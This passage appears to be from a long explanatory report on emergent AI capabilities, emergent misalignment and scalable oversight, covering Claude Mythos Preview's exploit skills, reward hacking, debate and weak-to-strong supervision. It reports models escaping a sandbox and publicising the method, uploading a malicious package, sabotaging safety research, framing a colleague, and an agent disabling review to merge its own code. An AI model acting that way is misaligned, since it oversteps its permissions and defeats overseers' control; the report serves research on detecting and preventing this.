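| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

On ten-part questions, raising the accuracy per part from 0.80 to 0.99 lifts the all-or-nothing score from 11% to 90%, while the average number of mistakes falls steadily from 2 to 0.1. Small tests exaggerate this jump. A model that gets half the parts right answers about one question in 1,000 perfectly, so on a test of 100 questions it would probably score zero and seem to have no ability.

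Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they gave partial credit to the same answers, the jumps became smooth improvements. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave full marks or none for a multiple-choice question.

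The argument is about sharp, unpredictable changes with scale, and it doesn't show that developers designed the abilities. Even if GPT-3's skill at addition grew smoothly, nobody had written an addition routine or set addition as the goal of training. Smooth growth helps someone deciding whether a model is safe to release only if somebody was measuring the relevant ability. An all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters. A break-in that needs ten steps fails if any step fails, so a modest improvement at each step can turn a model that hardly ever succeeds into one that usually does.

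### Jumps that better scoring doesn't remove

Later research found that some jumps remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training and compared their scores on two large sets of exam questions with their loss, the error they make in predicting text. Performance improved once the loss fell below a certain point, even when the researchers measured the probability a model gave to the right answer, which can change gradually.

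Chance may account for other jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared networks that learned addition from different random seeds. Their results on longer sums fell into clusters, even on a continuous measure of error. If larger networks are more likely to land in the successful cluster, a researcher who trains only one network of each size may see a sudden jump where the odds had risen gradually. (Retraining with a new seed also changed how the image classifiers discussed earlier handled pixelated photographs.)

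A sudden change can still be predictable. For *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their seeds and recorded when each learned to continue a repeated pattern. A simpler component, which attends to the previous piece of text, always had to form first. The time it formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977), typically with about 15% of training still to go before the ability appeared. Howe limits the claim to small models and to abilities with a known precursor, and nobody has published a list of precursors for hacking.

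### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-documented recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and did not release to the public. Anthropic's accompanying *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers with little human help.

Anthropic attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Claw Times quotes the company as writing, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* goes further, stating that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks. The first claim could be true without the second, because training on ordinary code would include a lot of bug-fixing, and some bugs are security flaws. Outsiders can't inspect the training data to check. Anthropic's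 explanation is still plausible, because a programmer who is good at working out how code fails has much of the skill an attacker needs.

Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable in general, so Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing its behaviour before allowing wide internal use, which began on 24 February. The existing tests then turned out to be too easy. The model solved all 35 hacking challenges in one set in each of ten attempts, and Anthropic concluded that the set could no longer measure its best models.

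A harder test used flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. The model received a collection of crashes and had to turn one into an exploit, code that takes control of the program. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Claw Times reports 181 successes for Mythos Preview. Almost all the successes used the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's defences, so the total overstates the danger to an ordinary Firefox user. But Mythos Preview still outperformed its predecessors after the testers removed those two flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's testers worried most about the model's combination of skills, which let it turn flaws into small footholds and then join these into a complete attack.

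Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The group included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and could use the model only for defensive security work. Anthropic funded up to $100 million of that use so that defenders could repair their software before similar models became widely available. It monitored the partners' use for misuse but didn't block their requests. In June it released the next model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use, and Anthropic says it has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as hacking. Mythos 5 was released without those safeguards to a small number of trusted partners.

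Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence in June 2026. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models write exploits, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The sceptics who had found the two models equal had been looking at results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview or at tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

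The review's conclusions about finding flaws were much less certain. In May, 21 major organisations reported 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Glasswing had paid for an enormous search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool whose developers had already used several AI scanners. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

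Mythos Preview's hacking ability was emergent in the sense that, by Anthropic's account, nobody designed it, but it was only partly unexpected. AISI, which has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. A forecaster who extended the trend would have expected this level of skill to arrive some months later than it did. Anthropic noticed the ability before any public release, though its own staff had been using early versions for six weeks by the time of the announcement.

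Some of the model's behaviour was harder to anticipate than its skill. In one test, a simulated user asked an early version to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. Anthropic reports that all the severe incidents of this kind involved early versions that had not yet received its most effective training against such behaviour.

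### Insecure code and misbehaviour elsewhere

Training can also change how a model behaves in areas that the training data never mentions. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for Python code with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards, the model sometimes responded to unrelated questions by expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended.

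The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that it was 20% on eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code and on insecure code presented as educational, and neither produced the effect (*Re-Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The educational result suggests that the model learned something from the apparent motive behind the code as well as from the code itself. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models in which educational insecure code did raise misalignment somewhat, which makes that control less conclusive.

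Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it beyond code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set made the model broadly misaligned. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Training on matching sets of correct answers did not cause broad misalignment.

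To find out why, the researchers separated GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, patterns that tend to become active for particular kinds of text. They selected 1,000 features that were more active after the fine-tuning than before, then strengthened or weakened them to see how the model's answers changed. Strengthening the most influential feature, which they called the "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

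Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and searched a million web pages for the text that activated them most. Stories about villains and domination recurred in that text. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to imitate bad characters from ordinary training text, without any developer intending it, and that fine-tuning on harmful answers makes those characters more prominent.

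### How well the effect replicates

Emergent misalignment is real but far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with secure code as the control, and trained each model twice with different seeds. They replicated the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both runs. Other kinds of data can affect smaller models more, and they found a stronger link between size and misalignment after training on medical data.

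Models trained on narrow medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of unrelated prompts in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026). But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle and very sensitive to minor features of the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models and found the two newest the least susceptible. All eight also became less coherent, and two lost more than five percentage points of general ability, so some apparently misaligned answers may come from a damaged model rather than a malicious persona.

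The known remedies require little extra work. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one with no detectable misalignment. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the task. Wang and colleagues removed the misbehaviour from a model trained on insecure code with about 200 examples of good behaviour. However, a developer has to suspect a problem before applying either remedy, and whether misalignment is detected depends on the questions used to test for it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites three practical remedies that reduced the misbehaviour, but some of it remained and appeared only in response to particular prompts, including harmless ones.

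### Reward hacking that spreads

Betley and colleagues deliberately chose harmful training data. A November 2025 study by Anthropic raised a more practical worry because it examined the effects of reward hacking, which can arise by accident whenever training rewards code for passing weak tests. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and sabotage safety research, although training had not rewarded any of these behaviours.

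*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) independently replicated this with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. The researchers used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail, and gave the model hints about how to cheat. One trick was to stop the program before any test ran. By the end, the models that had learned the tricks used them almost every time. The researchers then placed the models in unrelated scenarios. In one, the model worked as a trading assistant and could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law.

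Misalignment rose as models learned to cheat. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, which is good evidence that the cheating caused it rather than the extra training. A third group of models also cheated, but their training instructions described reward hacking as acceptable in this case. These models scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never cheated. As with the educational code, what the model learned seems to depend partly on whether the context presented the behaviour as wrong.

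The researchers also tried to teach a model in advance that reward hacking is a useful way to find weaknesses, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that said so. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its earlier answers to questions about its attitudes had not indicated that later training would have this effect.

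The evidence isn't unanimous. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from telling models that cheating was acceptable. Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on real coding tasks where it could cheat became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Jose and Stastny's training was also extreme, because the model could not succeed honestly and knew the tricks from the start. Companies have a good reason beyond code quality to remove weak tests from training, but nobody yet knows how much ordinary reward hacking it takes to change a model's behaviour elsewhere.

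### Elicitation and failed tests

Testers can miss an ability because they haven't tried hard enough to find it. Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of, for example by giving it better instructions, useful tools, more time or some fine-tuning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, says testers should aim for the performance that a motivated attacker could get with comparable effort. Otherwise, someone may find a better technique after release and show that the safeguards were too weak.

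Testers can show that a model has an ability by getting it to perform the task, but if they fail, the model may still be able to do it when they use another method. Suppose an attack works in 1% of independent attempts. Testers who try it 100 times have a 37% chance of seeing no success (0.99¹⁰⁰), while an attacker who tries it 1,000 times is almost certain to succeed. Testers could solve this problem by making more attempts, unless the attacker also has a better tool. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's finding that, on some tasks, changes in elicitation made a much bigger difference than changing the model version.

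Tests of Mythos Preview show how hard it is to interpret a failure. Outside testers gave an early version several simulated networks to attack. It completed one that would take an expert more than ten hours, but failed on another that simulated industrial equipment. Its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so Anthropic treated the results as a lower bound. In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version had completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts, which no model had managed before. This doesn't prove that the earlier version had a hidden ability, since the model had changed, but it does show that a reassuring result can quickly go out of date.

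A model may also perform below its ability. One that has learned to refuse hacking requests can look much like one that can't hack, so testers need a version without safeguards. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues mathematically that behavioural tests can't establish an upper limit on a model's ability unless the model cooperates, because a capable model can give exactly the same answers as a less capable one.

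Failed tests still provide evidence. If experts with good tools and plenty of time can't get a model to complete an attack, an amateur with a few hours probably can't either. A useful report therefore describes how hard the testers tried and whether results were still improving when they stopped. Google DeepMind's report leaves open how much effort is enough, since there is always another way to improve a model's performance.

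### Testing before and after release

Pre-release tests can also miss behaviour that occurs during the tests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude models had broken into real outside systems in four incidents during security exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public site from which most Python programmers install software, and 15 systems installed it.

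Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. None had included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. A search of about 141,000 records found three of the incidents. The fourth, from January, was found only in August, when staff were collecting records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. It also built a test from the most serious incident. In that test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The test can detect a repeat of this behaviour, but not kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has anticipated.

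Before release, developers need to test for abilities they didn't intend, with safeguards switched off and a serious effort to elicit those abilities. After any fine-tuning, they also need to test the model on subjects far from the new training data. For example, a clinic might fine-tune a chatbot on its receptionists' old replies, some of which contain outdated medical advice. The risk is probably small, since Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment from human-written data only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. Still, the clinic could ask both the original and the fine-tuned model the same questions, unrelated to the replies and drawn at random from a large and varied set. By the 3/n rule, it would need about 50 acceptable answers in a row from a model to be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of that model's answers to such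 questions are misaligned.

After release, people may find better instructions for a system and connect it to new tools, so an old test result no longer describes what the system can do, even if its weights have not changed. Developers should repeat the tests when this happens, and keep records that they can search again once they know what to look for. They can also release the system to a small group of users first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, which leaves time to add safeguards before everyone has access.

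## Supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check

Testers who give a model a task still have to judge the result, which gets harder as the work gets longer and more complicated. Suppose the clinic joins a group of 40, and AI agents replace all the clinics' booking and patient-record software in one pull request of 80,000 lines. A programmer who reads 400 lines an hour would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to read it once, and the agents might have another version ready the next morning.

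In this invented example, many patients have records at more than one clinic, and new software merges those records. If the allergy lists differ, the software keeps the more recent list and deletes the older one. A patient who told one clinic about a penicillin allergy in 2019, but forgot to mention it to another in 2024, loses the warning.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep supervision reliable when there is too much work, or the work is too hard, for people to check unaided. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues described the problem in 2016 as making good use of limited human oversight when training AI models. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people on most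 of the skills a task requires. The clinics face both problems, because their reviewers have too little time and may know less about databases than the agents do.

Most methods depend on help or criticism being easier to judge than the work itself. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) similarly assume that judging work is easier than producing it. They compare this to finding a round trip that visits every point on a map exactly once, which can take an enormous amount of computation, although anyone can check a proposed route by following it. They note that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether the 80,000 lines are safe, checking that answer is as hard as working it out. An explanation would give the reviewers something easier to check.

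For code, the assumption holds better for reports of faults than for assurances that there are none. If someone claims that the software loses allergies when it merges records, they can supply two test records for the staff to merge and check. No demonstration that short can show that the software never loses anything.

### Splitting the work into parts

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, has copies of a model answer them, and combines the answers. To judge software that moves clinics' patient records to a new database, the person might ask whether every old record arrives, who can open a record, and what happens when a patient has two. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer on its own. In the next round, the person works with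 copies of the improved model, which can handle larger questions.

This works only if a person directing several copies does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues point out that the team doesn't have to be efficient, since even a 10% improvement gives the model something to learn from.

The experiments tested the method on five small algorithmic problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the right answers. It needed at most 24,000 calls to the procedure that split the questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of right answers. However, that procedure was a program written for each problem, so the experiments don't show whether people can split real tasks well.

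Code is hard to check in pieces because many faults involve several parts at once. Suppose one part of the clinics' software sorts allergy lists by date and another keeps the first list it receives. Someone who checked either part alone would find nothing wrong. The large programs in the SpecBench experiments often failed this way, with features that worked separately but not together.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows mathematically that splitting a review also creates new chances for error. If software breaks one of its 1,000 requirements, a person who checks 50 at random has only a 5% chance of finding the failure. More checks improve those odds but, like extra reviewers, also raise the chance that someone rejects good work by mistake. Many small checks are therefore better than one big check only if each small check is much easier to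 do reliably.

### Training assistants to help with the judging

In reward modelling, people rate a model's work, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. Leike and colleagues proposed repeating this in stages, with agents trained at one stage helping people rate work at the next. They call this method recursive reward modelling.

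The clinics' developers would first train agents for narrow jobs that the staff can judge directly, such as listing every place where the code deletes medical data. The staff would use these agents to help rate complete versions of the software, and the developers would use the ratings to train the agent that writes it. That agent could later help people judge something larger, such as a records system for a whole country.

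In the version of iterated amplification that Christiano and colleagues tested, the model learns to reproduce the team's answer. Here the team only has to recognise good work, so the agent may find a solution that nobody on the team would have thought of.

The ratings have to cover everything that matters, though. If the staff rate speed, security and layout but not data loss, nothing in the training discourages the agent from deleting old allergy lists. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose what to assess and another look for omissions. They leave open whether mistakes would grow from stage to stage. For example, an assistant that overlooks deletions could help train a successor that deletes more.

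An agent can also learn to exploit errors in the predicted ratings. Leike and colleagues describe an experiment with Atari games in which an agent trained against a fixed predictor, and its predicted score kept rising while its real score collapsed. People can reduce this problem by rating new work throughout training. The researchers noticed the collapse because the games have scores, but patient-record software has no such score.

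### Two models argue before a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models by having them argue against each other. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and each model is trained to win that decision.

Two AI models might debate whether the new software preserves patients' medical information. One argues that it does, and the other replies that merging two records can delete an allergy. The first responds that the merged record keeps the latest allergy list. The second then identifies the line of code that deletes the older list and supplies two test records, only one of which mentions a penicillin allergy. The judge only has to merge these records and read a few lines of code.

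A debate can settle a large question quickly because it follows only the point in dispute. Suppose a model claims that the software moved all of about a million records correctly. Its opponent names the half of the records that contains an error, then the half of that half that contains it, and so on. After 20 halvings one record is left, which the judge can check by hand. Irving and colleagues prove that a judge with limited computing power could settle far harder problems by judging a debate between perfect players than by working alone.

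Debate between AI systems depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues tested this with pictures of handwritten digits. An honest program and a lying one each named a digit, then took turns revealing pixels to a judge that could see nothing else. With six pixels revealed, the honest program won on 88.9% of the pictures. When the six pixels were chosen at random instead, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Neither program could lie about a pixel. Disputes about code can be checked in a similar way, since a judge can look at a disputed line or run a disputed test.

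Debate fails if neither model has noticed the fault, which is likely when both are copies of the model that wrote the code. It can also fail if a dishonest model splits a false claim into so many plausible steps that its opponent can't find the wrong one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a form of debate meant to prevent this. The original scheme assumed that the honest side could run a number of computational steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes versions in which the honest side needs far fewer, even when the dishonest side uses exponentially many. But these results are theoretical, and a human judge may still side with whatever they already believed.

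### Training a model to write work that a weaker one can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model to write solutions that a smaller model could check. The large model was rewarded for convincing the small model, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The small model learned to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones, and training alternated between the two models for several rounds.

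If the clinics' developers used this method, the sneaky role might produce code that merges records neatly but silently drops old allergies. The small model would learn to catch such code, and the helpful role would learn to write code in which anyone can see what happens to each list.

Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school maths problems. Training the large model only to get correct answers made its solutions harder for people to judge under time pressure. With the new method, people became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the same training also produced a model that was better at fooling people. The helpful solutions were also correct less often than those of a model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

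The method requires known right answers during training. The maths problems had them, but developers would probably have to rely on tests to judge code, and stronger tests rejected almost a fifth of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. If no test includes a patient with two allergy lists, the faulty merge will count as correct in training, and the model will be rewarded for making it convincing.

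### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a strong model can learn the right lesson from flawed supervision. One of their motivating examples is a model that writes a million lines of code, where people can't reliably judge whether the code is safe or does what they intended.

In the clinics' case, reviewers could label 5,000 small code changes as safe or unsafe, and developers could fine-tune a strong model on the labels. If the model can already distinguish code that loses data from code that doesn't, this training may be enough to make its answers reflect that ability, even where the reviewers' labels were wrong. The staff could then ask it about the 80,000 lines.

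Burns and colleagues had no models stronger than people to test, so they used small models to supervise large ones. They measured the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

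When GPT-4 learned from a GPT-2-level model on language tasks, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. A training method that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much worse for reward modelling, where the model had to learn which ChatGPT answers people prefer. That is a bad sign for code, because judging whether software suits its users also involves preferences. The experiments also covered chess puzzles, but not the review of large programs.

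The strong model could also learn to predict its supervisors' decisions, including their mistakes. If reviewers regularly approve code that discards old lists, a model that imitates them will approve the clinics' merge. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate people more easily than their test models imitated the small supervisors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from a mathematical analysis that the supervisor's confidence needs to match how often it is right, and that too much training on its labels makes the strong model overfit to them.

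### Debate tested on code and puzzles

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that, as of October 2026, there was no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. The evidence therefore comes from experiments. In an early one, Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard questions while chatting with an unreliable model. The participants did substantially better than the model did alone, and better than they did without its help.

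*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports one of the few tests on code. A strong model solved a problem, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the "consultancy" version, the strong model also argued for its solution. In the debate version, a critic gave and defended its own verdict on the solution. The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

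The researchers scored judges on how well they recognised both correct and wrong solutions, so a judge that approved everything would score badly. The table shows how many more points judges scored with debate than with consultancy.

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
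| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

Debate clearly helped only one of the three pairs on code, and that gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions. It helped both pairs on the puzzles. In the one code pair and two puzzle pairs that benefited, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct ones as before.

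In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These judges also checked less themselves when they had a critic. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts and found that gpt-oss-20B had verified the solution in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

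Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent criticism, similar to the comments CriticGPT was trained to write, did about as well as a full debate.

Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Contest problems are also short and completely specified, unlike 80,000 lines of medical software. But the clinics could use the same test before relying on a critic. They could give the critic and the judge a few hundred old changes with known outcomes, see whether the critic is more accurate than the judge, and then see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

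### People and models as judges

The judge in a debate can be a person or a weaker model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that people benefited from debate more reliably than weaker models did. They ran five experiments with 507 people, using questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, not code. Participants chose between two statements, read an exchange in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again.

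Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, often the wrong one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Combining several people's answers after a debate, with more weight on the confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having people discuss the debate together did not raise accuracy further.

These gains are encouraging but small in absolute terms. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. After a debate, individuals still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time, which is too often for a clinic to rely on such judgements when approving medical software.

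Results for the model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Several models started above 84%, so they had less room to improve than the people did. When instructions gave the models true or false starting beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed. The study's title is therefore too sweeping, but its results are a good reason to test a model as a judge before letting it replace a person.

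Debate was designed as a way to train models on judges' verdicts, but neither Carro and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues did this training. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which debate training led to less reward hacking than training with ordinary AI feedback. In another study they cite, training raised accuracy on maths, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### When the supervised model is much stronger

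Oversight becomes less likely to succeed as the supervised model becomes more capable relative to its supervisor. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this with four games in which a guard model tries to stop an attacker. In the coding game, the attacker hides a fault in a short contest program. The attacker wins if the program still passes the original tests, gives a wrong answer on an input the attacker chose, and gets past the guard.

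The researchers gave each model Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the guard's rating in a game is G and the attacker's is A, the guard's chance of winning is

p = 1/(1 + 10^((A − G)/400)).

They also rated each model's general ability and calculated how often oversight would succeed against an attacker rated 400 points above the overseer. The success rate was 51.7% for debate on general-knowledge questions, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for hidden faults in code and 9.4% for a role-play about an AI trying to escape. The rates fell further for stronger attackers.

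Those figures already assume the best use of intermediate models. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which, once trusted, supervises the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the guard's rating in a game is 400 points higher than the attacker's when the two models are equally capable, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating. A guard facing an attacker 400 points more capable then wins half the time. With one intermediate model, each guard wins 76% of the time and both win 58% of the time. With three intermediate models, all four guards win only 52% of the time.

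The 10% for code was calculated from fitted lines, and the results of the actual games were less alarming. Even the strongest attackers hardly did better than 50% against the weakest guards. More capable attackers were more likely to produce a fault that worked, but no better at hiding it. However, Engels and colleagues note that the faults in the games were often obvious to people, while a real attack could be spread across many files. Their results support the general worry about large capability gaps better than they support a particular success rate for real software.

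### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and supervisors can read it for signs of trouble. OpenAI's auditors learned from GPT-5.2's reasoning that it had passed one test by recalling a later version of Django. An agent working on the clinics' software might write that it will keep only the latest allergy list because this is simpler, and a reviewer who searched the reasoning for "allergy" would find the decision in seconds.

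Models' visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable aid to oversight. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The institute also cautioned that other oversight methods can't yet fully replace reading that reasoning.

Even long written reasoning can mislead. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that it can leave out factors that influenced the answer. A reassuring passage is therefore weak evidence that the code is sound, though a worrying one is still a good reason to investigate. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking a model's claims, whether or not its explanation describes how it reached them. For example, if the agent writes that merging records preserves every allergy, the staff can merge some records and count the allergies.

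### Questions that remain matters of judgement

Splitting a task doesn't always produce parts that anyone can check mechanically. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to plans to have AI agents research how to keep more advanced AI safe. They argue that existing oversight methods assume a person can judge each part correctly, but that human judgement is systematically flawed on some parts of this research.

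The clinics' debate ends with a line of code and two test records, but whether the line is a fault is partly a medical question. The newer list may omit penicillin because the patient forgot to mention it, or because a doctor tested the patient and found no allergy. Keeping every old entry can also harm patients, since a false warning can stop them from getting the best drug. Doctors could reasonably disagree about what the software should do.

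Bowkis and colleagues also warn that checks of separate parts can rest on the same wrong assumption, such as that the newest list is always right, just as AI reviewers can miss the same defects. Reviewers who don't know that the checks share an assumption will be too confident in the combined result when every check passes.

Training can make the remaining errors harder to find. If people reward work that looks right to them, the mistakes that survive tend to be the ones they don't notice.

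Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a question still helps if each judgement is easier than the original question. No doctor would have found the allergy problem in 80,000 lines, but many could discuss it sensibly after seeing the two records. Better-chosen judges, training and structured discussion among experts can also improve judgement. To reduce the problem of shared assumptions, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can examine closely. The reviewers would then depend on the agents to preserve what matters.

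For most software, people can also correct a judgement later. The group could try the new system at one clinic and keep the old allergy lists in case the merge is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about cases where later correction is impossible, because people could wrongly conclude that an advanced AI system is safe and discover the error only after catastrophic harm. Their objection is therefore much weaker for the clinics' software than for the research they have in mind. But the doctors can help only if someone recognises that choosing between two allergy lists is a medical decision and brings it to them.

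## Who decides what is released and who answers for it

Suppose the doctors have settled how the software should merge two allergy lists, and the group's director, who can't read code, must decide whether all 40 clinics switch to it. One argument is that the director doesn't need to read code, because people stay in control as long as they keep making the important decisions, above all what to release. Directors already approve new buildings without checking the engineers' calculations.

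But "a human decides" can mean several things. Authority is the power to refuse a release and have the refusal take effect. Evidence is what the director knows about the software when she decides. Accountability is about who bears the harm if she is wrong and who has to remedy it. The clinic's part-time developer had full authority over the booking page but accepted it after only skimming it. The patient who arrived two hours late bore the harm but had no say in the decision.

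Authority over releases has to be enforced by a control that agents can't change. In Transluce's study, an agent switched off the review requirement and then merged its own changes. That authority also does little good without evidence of which releases are harmful. If 5 in every 100 releases would do harm, and a director refuses 20 of the 100 without knowing which ones those are, she will on average stop one harmful release and hold up 19 harmless ones.

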